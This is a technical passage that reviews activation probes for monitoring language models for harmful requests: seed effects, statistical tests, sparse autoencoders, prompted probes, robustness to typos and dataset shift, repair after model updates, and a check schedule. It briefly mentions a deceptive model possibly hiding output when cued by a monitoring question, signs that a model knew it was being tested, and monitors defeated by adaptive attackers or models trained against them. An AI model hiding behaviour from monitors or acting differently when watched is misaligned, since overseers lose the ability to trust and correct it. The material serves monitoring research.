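A seed determines a probe's random starting weights. It makes little difference to a linear probe trained to completion, but a probe that contains a neural network can end up with quite different weights with each seed.

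For the cyber tests, Kramár and colleagues trained every design with 100 seeds and kept the run with the lowest validation error. The table shows the weighted test errors as percentages. The "median seed" is the run with the median validation error, and the last column shows the run with the lowest test error.

| Probe | Median seed | Chosen on validation data | Lowest on test data |
|---|---|---|---|
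| Linear, mean | 6.4 | 6.2 | 6.1 |
| Attention | 3.8 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| Rolling-window attention | 2.7 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| Rolling-window training, 20 heads, MultiMax in use | 7.6 | 4.5 | 2.2 |

An operator could not pick the runs in the last column without seeing the test answers. But a researcher who tried many seeds could report attention's best test result, 1.8%, which looks better than the 2.6% for a properly selected rolling-window probe. With the 20-head design, the median run does worse than the linear probe and the selected run does better, so a single training run could have supported either conclusion.

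Kramár and colleagues found that, across ten designs, choosing the best seed on validation data lowered the test error by 0.8 points on average and 0.3 points at the median. The best design's median run had an error 3.9 points lower than the linear probe's median run according to the paper's text, or 3.7 points lower according to its table. They conclude that architecture matters over 13 times as much as seed selection, but that ratio uses the median gain, and it falls to about five with the average gain.

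The reported ratio of about ten for the public tasks depends on the undertrained linear probe. The attention probe leads logistic regression by 0.032, only about three times the 0.011 that the best seed adds on average. The advice to compare designs before searching through seeds still seems right, though the benefit is smaller than claimed.

Searching through many designs creates the same problem as searching through many seeds. In the AlphaEvolve search, validation error fell sharply early on. Kramár and colleagues believe much of this drop came from designs that got lucky seeds. They reduced the effect by scoring each design on several seeds.

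They also estimated how often the best of 100 runs of one design would beat the best of 100 runs of another. Their selected rolling-window probe beat the mean-pooled linear probe every time and the plain attention probe more than 99.6% of the time, but beat AlphaEvolve's final design only 51% of the time. These estimates account for variation between random seeds, but they keep the test prompts fixed, so they don't show whether the ranking would hold on new prompts.

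### Sampling error and paired tests

If a monitor classifies a share *p* of *n* independent test prompts correctly, the usual 95% margin is

margin = 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

If a monitor is 88% accurate on 1,700 prompts, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.88 × 0.12/1,700) ≈ 0.015, or 1.5 percentage points. Its accuracy on all prompts of this kind could plausibly be between 86.5% and 89.5%. If a second monitor with similar accuracy were tested on a different set of 1,700 prompts, the margin on the difference between their accuracies would be about 2.2 points.

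It doesn't follow that a one-point gain is noise. When both monitors classify the same prompts, an unusually hard set lowers both scores, and most of the shared luck cancels. Only the prompts that exactly one monitor gets right affect the difference. In both of these made-up cases, the richer monitor gets 17 more prompts right than the linear probe, a gain of one point:

| | Monitors that mostly agree | Monitors that often disagree |
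|---|---|---|
| Only the richer monitor is right | 29 | 109 |
| Only the linear probe is right | 12 | 92 |
| Gain | 1.0 point | 1.0 point |
| 95% margin on the gain | 0.7 points | 1.6 points |

McNemar's test considers only the prompts that exactly one monitor classifies correctly, and calculates how often a fair coin would split them at least this unevenly. A split at least as uneven as 29 to 12 would happen about 1% of the time, so the gain is probably real. A split at least as uneven as 109 to 92 would happen about a quarter of the time. On 1,700 prompts, a gain of one percentage point is significant at the conventional 5% level only if there are no more than about 70 such prompts. Even then, the gain may be too small to justify a more complex monitor.

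The TPC's gains of up to 1.35 F1 points on WildGuardMix could therefore be real. Its higher-degree terms only adjust the score of a frozen linear probe, so the two monitors may agree on most prompts. The published averages don't show how often they disagree. The TPC did better on all four language models, but all four were tested on the same prompts, so the results are not independent.

For F1, AUROC or recall at a fixed false positive rate, an operator can use a paired bootstrap. The operator draws 1,700 prompts at random from the test set, allowing repeats, computes the metric for both monitors on that sample, and subtracts one value from the other. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences is a 95% confidence interval for the difference between the monitors.

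Prompts that share an origin should stay together in these samples. Kramár and colleagues, for example, made their 17,108 test jailbreaks by applying many disguises to a much smaller set of attacks. Treating these jailbreaks as independent would make the interval too narrow.

A weighted measure can also depend on just a few prompts. In the Gemini tests, one extra false alarm among the 812 long ordinary prompts adds about 0.05 points to the weighted error. Three such false alarms would account for nearly all of the gap between Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

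### Sparse autoencoder features

If a feature in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary corresponded to "request for a weapon", a probe could use it directly and might need fewer examples. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this idea on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, using Gemma 2 9B and existing sparse autoencoders with up to a million features. They repeated the core experiments on Llama 3.1 8B.

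For each task, they kept the 16 or 128 features whose averages differed most between the two classes and fitted logistic regression to those. The baselines were five standard methods applied to the raw activations, including logistic regression and a small neural network. For every method, they chose from ten settings.

The researchers then simulated a practitioner who picks the method with the best validation AUROC for each task, with and without sparse autoencoder probes among the options. With up to 1,024 training examples and balanced classes, the practitioner picked a sparse autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and including these probes slightly lowered the average test AUROC. Adding an option can lower the test score, even though it can never lower the best validation score, because the new option may score best on validation by luck.

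To test harder conditions, Kantamneni and colleagues varied the number of training examples from 2 to 1,024, made one class as rare as 5%, and flipped up to half the labels. On average, the new features gave no meaningful improvement in any of these settings.

They often did worse than logistic regression when the test data differed from the training data. In a task that required detecting the phrase "living room", a single feature scored 0.99 on English prompts but 0.64 after translation into French, because it did not respond to the French phrase.

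Pooling explains why earlier work at Anthropic had reported a small advantage for these features. That work took each feature's highest value over all the tokens. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on 60 tasks, the features beat baselines that read only the last token on 19.6% of the tasks, compared with 2.2% when both the features and the baselines used only the last token. The features' share of wins fell to 8.7% once the baselines could also use attention pooling.

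The features did help the researchers find faults in the data. One feature that separated human from AI-written text responded mainly to punctuation, which revealed that the AI texts more often ended in a full stop. The researchers also found this fault using logistic regression, by looking at which tokens it scored highest in a large body of text. In a grammar dataset with many wrong labels, one feature did considerably better than logistic regression on the mislabelled examples, although the two were about equally accurate overall.

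The sparse autoencoders in this study date from 2023 and 2024, and newer designs could do better. The researchers found a slight upward trend across eight designs, but it was not statistically significant. In 2026, Kramár and colleagues showed on some of the same tasks that attention probes, which don't use a sparse autoencoder, can improve on logistic regression.

### Prompted probes

A prompted probe reads a model's activations after someone asks the model about the text. Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, tested this at OpenAI on a version of GPT-4o. They put a passage into a new prompt, added a question such as whether the passage contains violence, and trained a linear probe on the last token's activation. Probes that read activations after someone asks a model about its own lies work similarly.

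The study compared prompted probes with ordinary last-token probes, sparse autoencoder probes and the model's own "yes" or "no" answers. The tasks were to detect harassment and violence in 2,610 expert-labelled passages, identify wrong answers among 10,000 replies to factual questions, and classify the sentiment of about 10,000 film reviews. The study used 80% of each dataset for training and the rest for testing.

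Prompted probes generally needed the fewest labelled examples. With plenty of examples, sparse autoencoder probes did about as well, and even the ordinary probe could beat the model's own answer. All the probes were substantially better than that answer at detecting factual errors. When the researchers trained the probes on English and tested them on other languages, or trained them on one text format and tested them on another, prompted probes matched or beat ordinary ones in all four comparisons, while sparse autoencoder probes sometimes did worse.

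These results look more favourable to sparse autoencoders than those of Kantamneni and colleagues, but Tillman and Mossing did not include an attention-pooled probe on raw activations. Their best sparse autoencoder probe combined information from every token, while the ordinary probe used only the last token. This advantage disappeared on film reviews, where the last token apparently contains most of the signal.

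The moderation results are also imprecise. The harassment test set has 149 positive and 373 negative passages, so an AUROC of 0.90 would have a margin of error of roughly 0.03. A paired test could detect a smaller difference, but the paper shows its AUROCs only as curves.

A sparse autoencoder takes a lot of computation to train, and OpenAI's used 136 billion tokens before fine-tuning. But the finished probe built on it needs only about 1,000 of the autoencoder's 512,000 features. At the width of Gemma 3 27B, that would take about 5.4 million multiplications per token, which is a thousand times as many as a linear probe needs but still far fewer than running the model takes.

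A prompted probe requires the model to read the passage again. If the question comes after the passage, the model can reuse one reading for many questions, so an operator can check for harassment, violence and other harms with little extra compute per category. But a second reading by the full model takes too much compute for many services to apply it to every request, so the method fits better as the second stage of a cascade.

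At that stage, it competes with dedicated text classifiers. Tillman and Mossing did not test a fine-tuned model, but they mention that a much smaller one trained on more data matched or slightly exceeded their best methods on moderation. They also warn that a deceptive model might treat the monitoring question as a cue to hide harmful output. An ordinary probe uses no question, so it cannot provide that cue.

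### Rules over several detectors

*GAVEL* (Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2026) replaces one broad detector of harm with rules that combine many narrow ones. Each narrow detector looks for a "cognitive element", such as making a threat or telling someone to click a link. A rule for phishing might require that the model is creating content and that the content tells its reader to click something, grant access or reveal personal information.

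To train the detectors, the researchers collect hundreds of short texts for each element and have the model revise them while thinking about that element. They record the outputs of the attention blocks at several neighbouring layers. A single classifier learns to estimate, for every token, the probability that each element is present. An operator can write a new rule using existing elements without further training, and each alarm shows which elements triggered it.

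The classifier uses values the model already computes, and Rozenfeld and colleagues report that it can run alongside the model in real time. It therefore needs little enough extra compute to monitor every request. False alarms are a greater concern, because most of their experiments count an element as present if it appears anywhere in the conversation, which is equivalent to max pooling.

If the classifier wrongly detects each of two elements on one token in 10,000, with independent errors, a rule that requires both elements would fire in about 3% of harmless 2,000-token conversations and about 75% of harmless 20,000-token conversations. A shorter window, which the researchers suggest as an option, would reduce these false alarms.

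The classifier learns from examples of one element at a time, but a rule usually needs several. Rozenfeld and colleagues report that 54% of the malicious conversations it detected had tokens with more than one element, as evidence that it can recognise combinations. But that figure excludes the conversations it missed, and it may have missed them because elements overlapped. A fair test would compare the system with a linear probe trained directly on phishing, and with the same rule applied to one linear probe per element, all at the same low false positive rate.

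### Turning activations into text

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) trains two copies of the model under study. One copy turns an activation into text, and the other, cut off at the layer the activation came from, learns to rebuild the activation from that text. Training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction. After training, the reconstructions account for 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations.

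The descriptions can reveal things that the model does not write. The researchers used them to look for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 believed it was being tested. They generated descriptions for 50 random tokens from the responses in each conversation, and a grader flagged the conversation if any description mentioned a test. The grader flagged test conversations more often than conversations from real use, even where the model had written almost nothing about being tested.

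Running this on every request would take far more compute than answering the request. If each description has 200 tokens, a model as large as Claude must write 10,000 tokens to produce 50 of them, 20 times the length of a 500-token answer. The grader then has to read all 50 descriptions.

The evidence doesn't support such use either. The descriptions often contain false details, such as quotations that never appeared in the conversation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise readers to trust general themes that recur across neighbouring tokens more than specific claims. The procedure flagged two of 50 ordinary coding conversations, both about designing evaluations. With a sample this small, the true flag rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%.

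The researchers also measured whether the descriptions preserve known facts about a text, and note that a language model given the text would probably score well on all these tests. Such a model is the obvious alternative for monitoring harmful requests. The descriptions are more useful in audits. When an early version of Opus 4.6 switched unprompted into Russian and other languages, they helped investigators trace the behavior to faulty training data.

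## Keeping a monitor accurate when inputs or the model change

Even a fair comparison shows how well a monitor performs only on the data and language model tested. After deployment, users bring new topics and developers update the model, while the probe keeps its old weights and threshold.

### Three changes and their repairs

Three different changes can make a deployed monitor less accurate, and a repair for one may do nothing for another.

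| Change | Sign | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| All scores move but keep their order | The alarm rate changes, while AUROC on newly labelled examples stays the same | Set a new threshold |
| The useful direction in the activations changes | AUROC falls, but a probe retrained on new activations does well | Retrain the probe |
| The standard of harm changes | Reviewers who apply the current policy disagree with the old labels | Relabel the data, then retrain |

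Suppose the scores of harmless requests follow a normal distribution with a mean of −3 and a standard deviation of 1, and the threshold is 0. Then 0.135% of harmless requests score above the threshold. If every score rises by 1, that share grows to 2.28%, or about 17 times as many false alarms. The table also includes harmful requests, whose scores have a mean of 1 and the same standard deviation.

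| Change in every score | Harmless requests flagged | Harmful requests caught | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.003% | 50.0% | 0.998 |
| None | 0.135% | 84.1% | 0.998 |
| +1 | 2.28% | 97.7% | 0.998 |

Neither shift changes AUROC, because each moves every score by the same amount. Moving the threshold to 1 after the upward shift, or to −1 after the downward one, restores the original error rates exactly. The downward shift is harder to notice because false alarms almost stop, which an operator might take for an improvement even though the monitor now misses half of the harmful requests.

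An operator can often set the new threshold without labels. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, recent traffic is almost entirely harmless, so the score that 0.135% of it exceeds is close to the right threshold for a 0.135% false-alarm rate. But alarms can also rise because real attacks have increased, and a higher threshold would let some of those attacks through. Someone should therefore read a sample of the new alarms before changing the threshold.

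Resetting a monitor's threshold may not restore its recall, even when its AUROC has barely changed. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) tested a linear probe on the last token of the user's message in Llama-3.1-8B. They added about three ordinary typing slips to each test message, such as hitting a neighbouring key or leaving out a full stop. The probe's AUROC fell only from 0.998 to 0.993, but its recall at a 1% false positive rate fell from 97.4% to 85.4%, even with the threshold reset for the messages with typos. The typos had caused some harmful messages to score below harmless ones, and moving the threshold doesn't change that ranking.

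A probe can seem to fail when the standard of harm has changed, as with the WildGuardMix probes on ToxicChat. Retraining it on more examples with the old labels would only make it match the old standard more closely.

### Failure on new datasets

The best-known evidence that probes fail on new data comes from Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*. They trained linear classifiers on the last token's activation at the last layer of seven models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 families. They took at most 500 prompts from each dataset, drawing harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions, and harmful ones from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions.

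The probes were at least 98.8% accurate on held-out prompts from the same datasets. On new datasets, they correctly passed 79% to 95% of the prompts in Dolly, another collection of ordinary instructions. But they caught only 0% to 30.5% of the harmful requests in HarmBench and 0.4% to 43.4% of those in AdvBench, a similar collection.

HarmBench and AdvBench contain only harmful prompts, so accuracy on them is recall at one fixed threshold. A low figure could therefore mean only that the scores had shifted relative to the threshold. That can't fully explain the result for at least one probe, on Gemma 3 27B, which flagged 10.2% of the harmless Dolly prompts and none of the HarmBench prompts. Raising the threshold can't make the probe flag more prompts, so it catches nothing in HarmBench at any false positive rate up to 10.2% on Dolly.

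Wang and colleagues suspected that the probes had learned surface cues, so they first trained naive Bayes classifiers, which use only counts of words and short word sequences. On held-out prompts from the training datasets, these classifiers scored between 84% and 100%, and most exceeded 95%. A classifier can therefore pass the usual tests by counting words, though this doesn't establish that the probes use the same words.

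The controlled tests showed more directly that the phrasing of the harmful datasets was enough to trigger many false alarms. GPT-4o rewrote harmful prompts to make them harmless while keeping their grammar and length, turning "How to make a bomb" into "How to make a bread". Probes trained on the original harmful prompts still flagged 63% to 92% of the rewritten ones. When GPT-4o then paraphrased the harmless rewrites, the probes correctly classified 83% to 100% of them as harmless.

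The probes also reacted to individual words. They flagged 40% to 80% of the safe prompts in XSTest, which use alarming words harmlessly, as in a question about killing a Python process. When Wang and colleagues asked three of the language models directly whether a prompt was harmful, the models classified at least 96.5% of each dataset correctly. The models could evidently recognise the harm, but the probes had not learned to detect it from the activations.

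The share of rewrites flagged in the rewriting test doesn't predict the false alarm rate in use, because the rewrites differ from ordinary harmless traffic. Wang and colleagues told GPT-4o to choose replacements that sounded or looked like the original words, which produced odd phrases such as "lauder clothes" for "launder money".

Experiments by Wang and colleagues support the conclusion that probes learn surface patterns when the training data lets them rely on phrasing. Nearly every training prompt with the phrasing of a harmful dataset was harmful, so training did not push the probes to use anything else. This is narrower than the paper's own conclusion, that learning surface patterns is inherent in probing.

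### Why some probes transfer

Other probes have transferred much better. For example, McKenzie and colleagues trained their high-stakes probe only on synthetic conversations and tested it on six other datasets. Differences in training data explain much of why some probes transfer better than others.

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) collected about 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets. The prompts included harmful requests, disguised requests and prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in material an AI agent will read. After merging two related datasets, he used leave-one-dataset-out evaluation, training on 16 of the resulting 17 datasets and testing on the one left out. Like Wang and colleagues, he fitted linear probes to activations at the last user token in the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, so the two studies' results on shared test sets are roughly comparable.

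| Training data | AdvBench caught | HarmBench caught | Dolly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca and ForbiddenQuestions | 15.2% | 7.5% | 5.8% |
| Alpaca and BeaverTailsEval | 41.7% | 29.0% | 14.0% |
| Every dataset except the one tested | 90.8% | 42.8% | 0.4% |

The first two rows are from Wang and colleagues and the third is from Fomin. The broader training data gave higher recall on both harmful sets and fewer false alarms on Dolly, so a lower threshold cannot explain the improvement. The studies differ in other ways, such as prompt formatting, but the gap on AdvBench is very large. Similar requests in the training data also helped recall on AdvBench. The probe trained on broader data still missed more than half of the HarmBench requests.

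Variety therefore helped, but it didn't remove the problem. Fomin's probe had an AUROC of 0.996 in ordinary cross-validation, where every dataset contributes to both training and testing, but only 0.912 when whole datasets were left out of training. On three other models, AUROC fell by 0.080 to 0.165. Results on the same dataset also differed greatly between models. At the default threshold, the probe on Llama caught 98.9% of one set of prompt injections, while the probe on a small Qwen model caught none of them.

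Part of the reason is that 11 of the 17 datasets were entirely harmful or entirely harmless. Any feature that identifies one of these datasets, such as the layout of an email, also reveals the label. A classifier could identify a prompt's dataset from the last layer's activation 89.1% of the time. Fomin tried seven standard remedies, including reweighting the examples and removing the directions that best identified the datasets. None changed average accuracy on new datasets by more than 1.75 points. Removing the directions improved results on one dataset by 21.4 points but lowered them on another by 34.4, which suggests that some of these directions also carried information about harm.

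Building the contrast into the training data may work better. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes on XSTest itself, where a question about killing a Python process has a counterpart about killing a person. On held-out kinds of prompts, the probes' AUROC ranged from 0.878 to 0.931 across four models, compared with 0.728 for the best text-only classifier, so the probes detected more than vocabulary.

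Much of that advantage disappeared on OR-Bench, which includes harmless prompts that sound dangerous. The probes scored between 0.669 and 0.840 there, compared with 0.640 for the text classifier. At their default thresholds, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of these harmless prompts, and at most 3% of ordinary instructions. Their scores had also shifted, so a threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic ones in OR-Bench. This monitor needs both a new threshold and better training data.

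Test design accounts for some of the disagreement between studies. Wang and colleagues reported accuracy at a fixed threshold, which can fall if all scores shift by the same amount. McKenzie and colleagues reported mainly AUROC, which such a shift can't lower. The choice of harmless examples also matters. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025) trained a separate probe for each kind of harm and took the highest of their estimates. On Llama-3.1-8B, this method had high accuracy on HarmBench at intermediate layers, but the harmless test prompts were school mathematics problems, which are easy to distinguish from requests for help with a crime. The choice of layer alone can't explain the good result, since Wang and colleagues also tried a middle layer and caught less than half of the AdvBench prompts.

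Changing where the probe reads activations can also help. David and Fomin (2026) extended Tillman and Mossing's prompted probes to three newer open models in *Prompted to Discriminate*. They append a 29-token instruction to classify the message, read the activation at the end of the instruction, then discard the instruction so it cannot affect the answer.

Adding an instruction to classify the input as malicious or benign improved the probes on datasets left out of training. Mean AUROC rose by 0.038 for a Llama model and 0.032 for a Gemma model, but by only 0.006 for a Qwen model whose probe was already strong. An instruction to label the input "A" or "B", with the labels unexplained, worked almost as well, so being asked to classify seems to matter more than the categories. The improvement is in ranking, so an operator who adds the instruction still has to retrain the probe and set a new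 threshold. Fomin and David both work at Zenity, a security company, and their studies share many datasets, so their results are not fully independent.

Training on more sources has not made probes reliable on unanticipated inputs. Kramár and colleagues conclude from their work on Gemini that distribution shift remains a difficult problem for both probes and language-model classifiers.

### Whether extra capacity helps under shift

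A probe with more parameters can learn a more complex rule for harm, but also more complex cues to which dataset an input came from. Evidence is mixed on whether larger probes work better than smaller ones when both read the same vector.

Wang and colleagues compared linear classifiers with a small neural network on Gemma 3 4B. All of them scored only about 23% to 30% on the harmless rewrites. After paraphrasing, the network scored 90.2%, compared with 82.7% for the main linear classifier. On Llama-3.1-8B, Fomin found that a neural network was slightly less accurate than a linear probe on new datasets (80.1% compared with 81.8%). Extra capacity helped most clearly on ToxicChat, where the polynomial classifier outperformed a linear probe, but that result comes from one layer of one model.

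Sparse autoencoder features did not consistently help either. In Fomin's tests, they lowered accuracy on new datasets from 81.8% to 74.5% for Llama but raised it from 68.3% to 76.2% for Gemma 3 27B.

Reading more tokens helped more consistently. With the typing slips, a linear probe on the last token lost 12.0 points of recall and a neural network on the same token lost 12.5. A linear probe on the average of the last 16 tokens lost only 0.9, and probes that read the whole message lost at most 0.5. A typo near the end of a message strongly affects the last activation, but pooling over more tokens dilutes its effect. Adding a fixed 30-token text after the message reduced the loss for last-token probes to 0.6 points.

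David and colleagues also tested five designs on datasets left out of training. The table uses the seven datasets that contain both harmful and harmless prompts.

| Probe | Tokens read | Average of the seven AUROCs | AUROC with all scores in one ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Last | 0.814 | 0.796 |
| Linear, mean | Last 16 | 0.863 | 0.845 |
| Neural network, mean | All | 0.844 | 0.747 |
| Attention | All | 0.918 | 0.810 |
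| MultiMax | All | 0.879 | 0.839 |

The attention probe ranked prompts best within each dataset, but its performance fell by 0.108 when the scores from all seven datasets went into one ranking. The linear probes' performance fell by only 0.018. This suggests that the same attention probe score means different things on different datasets, so the attention probe depends more than the linear probes do on a suitable threshold for each kind of traffic.

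The test probably exaggerates this problem, though. Each left-out dataset requires its own training run, so the single ranking mixes scores from seven probes. The scale of a neural network's scores can vary between runs, but a deployed monitor would use a probe from just one run. The averages are also imprecise because AUROC varied widely between datasets, with a standard deviation of 0.164 for the last-token linear probe.

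Better pooling therefore handles shift more reliably than a more complex classifier on the same vector, and the results on long Gemini prompts support this. An operator who chooses a more complex probe should plan to reset its threshold more often.

### After a model update

Updating a model changes its activations, which can invalidate a probe even if the users and their requests stay the same. Duan (June 2026) tested this in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* by training linear probes for four tasks on the original Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B models, then applying the probes unchanged after 12 kinds of update.

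Five of the updates were forms of quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits so that it takes fewer resources to run. The others used LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small set of additional weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Three LoRA updates taught the models to follow instructions, refuse unsafe requests and remove personal data from text. Three more merged the same additional weights into the original ones. The last, QLoRA, fine-tuned a quantized model.

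Duan measured 2,520 combinations of model, task, update, layer and training run. He counted a fall in AUROC of at least 0.05 as a large drop and an AUROC below 0.70 as a failure.

| Update | Combinations | Large drop | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| All quantization | 840 | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | 43.3% | 13.75% |
| Merged LoRA | 720 | 43.2% | 13.75% |
| QLoRA | 240 | 53.75% | 13.75% |

Quantization is meant to preserve the original model's calculations, while fine-tuning changes them on purpose. The contrast is convincing, but the percentages are less precise than the number of combinations suggests, because the last three rows come from only four separate fine-tuning runs per model. Each combination of task and update also appears at six layers with five training runs. The percentages include layers that an operator might never have chosen.

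The target of the monitor mattered almost as much. Across all updates, 57.1% of the probes for personal data had a large drop, compared with 35.9% for harmful requests, 21.0% for high-stakes conversations and 7.9% for a task based on XSTest. For harmful requests, the median fall in AUROC was only 0.024, but the median fall in recall at a 1% false positive rate was 10 points. That recall figure is noisy because the test set had only about 150 harmless prompts, so one or two of them determined the threshold. Even so, a check of AUROC alone could miss a serious loss of recall.

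Tsatsos found much less damage. He applied probes from four base models, which had no chat training, to two successors of each: the developer's chat model and a reasoning model trained on the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1. The change in AUROC ranged from −0.011 to +0.027 on XSTest and from −0.015 to +0.053 on OR-Bench.

This happened even though the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one had rotated by 17° to 35°. If each class were spread equally in all directions around its average and rotation were the only change, a probe would keep a fraction of the separation between the classes equal to the cosine of the angle. A 30° rotation would leave 87% of the separation, lowering an AUROC of 0.90 to about 0.87. The probes on the reasoning models kept 88% to 98%, somewhat more than this formula gives for their angles, so a large rotation alone is a poor reason to discard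 a probe.

The two studies may conflict less than they appear to. Both found that probes trained on XSTest still work well after model updates, and Duan's worst results were for other tasks. Tsatsos also averaged the last eight tokens, while Duan used only the final one. Although AUROC stayed stable in Tsatsos's study, the probes flagged more of OR-Bench's harmless but dangerous-sounding prompts on the reasoning models (38–68%) than on the base models (29–42%). Neither study tested a very large commercial model.

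Duan also tried to predict which probes would deteriorate, using only information available before testing the updated model, including the type of update, the layer, the probe's original accuracy and the spread of the activations. For a family of updates left out of training, the rank correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.72, compared with 0.58 for simple averages from past results. For a model left out of training, it was 0.67 compared with 0.64, a smaller improvement than he had required in advance. Such predictions can help an operator choose which probes to check first, but they can't replace testing the probes on the updated model.

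### Repairing a probe without new labels

Retraining a monitor on the updated model's activations usually restores its accuracy. In 42 cases, retraining recovered a median of 98.1% of the lost AUROC, so the models still represented the relevant distinction. The operator can reuse the original labels if they have kept the texts and the standard of harm hasn't changed.

Duan's cheaper repair needs no labels at all:

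1. Run the same unlabelled prompts through the old model and the updated one.
2. Fit a matrix *A* that turns each new activation *z* into an approximation of the old one.
3. Apply the old probe to *Az*.

For a linear probe, the third step adds no computation when the probe runs. Because *w*·(*Az*) = (*A*ᵀ*w*)·*z*, the operator can calculate the new weights *A*ᵀ*w* once and apply them directly to *z*. The same calculation works for each weighted sum inside a truncated polynomial classifier, though Duan tested only linear probes.

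He tried the repair in 216 cases, of which 105 had not deteriorated enough to need it. It succeeded in the other 111 without needing any labelled examples. He leniently counted regaining half of the lost AUROC as success, but the measured results were better than that. The probes for personal data had lost 0.13 to 0.15 AUROC, and the best version of the repair brought them back to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 originally. Randomly pairing old and new activations made the probes much worse, as expected if the repair relies on real correspondences.

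The operator has to run the old model during the repair, so they shouldn't delete it when the new one goes live. They also still need labelled examples to confirm that the repair worked and to measure recall at the new threshold. The repair can only restore the old probe's behaviour, so if that probe relied on surface cues, the repaired one will too.

### A schedule of checks

These intervals are a reasonable starting point for a large service. A smaller one may need longer intervals to collect enough alarms.

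| When | What to check | What to do if it has changed |
|---|---|---|
| Daily | Alarm rate, share of requests escalated and the highest percentiles of the scores | Read a sample of alarms, then reset the threshold if they are mostly false |
| Weekly | Labels for a random sample of alarms and of requests just below the threshold | Find the topics or formats responsible and add examples of them to the training data |
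| Before an update to the model, its system prompt or the conversation format | Scores, AUROC and recall on a fixed set of labelled prompts, before and after | Realign or retrain the probe, then reset the threshold |
| Every few months | Recall on each data source when training leaves that source out | Collect more varied data where recall is low |
| When the policy on harm changes | Agreement between old labels and new ones on a sample | Relabel the affected categories and retrain |

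Comparing scores on the fixed prompts with scores on live traffic helps locate the cause of a change. If scores on the fixed prompts move, the model or the software that runs it has changed. If they stay the same while scores on live traffic move, the inputs have changed. A quantized version of the model needs this check too, although Duan's results suggest that it will usually pass.

Random samples of traffic usually contain too few attacks to measure how many the monitor misses. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, a sample of 1,000 has only about a 10% chance of containing a harmful one. The operator needs a separate collection of harmful examples and should keep adding to it. Adding only confirmed alarms would fill the collection with attacks the monitor already catches. It should also include cases found by users, hired testers and a language model that checks a random share of the requests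 the probe did not flag.

Attackers who adapt to a monitor, and models trained against one, can defeat it even when it passes all these checks.
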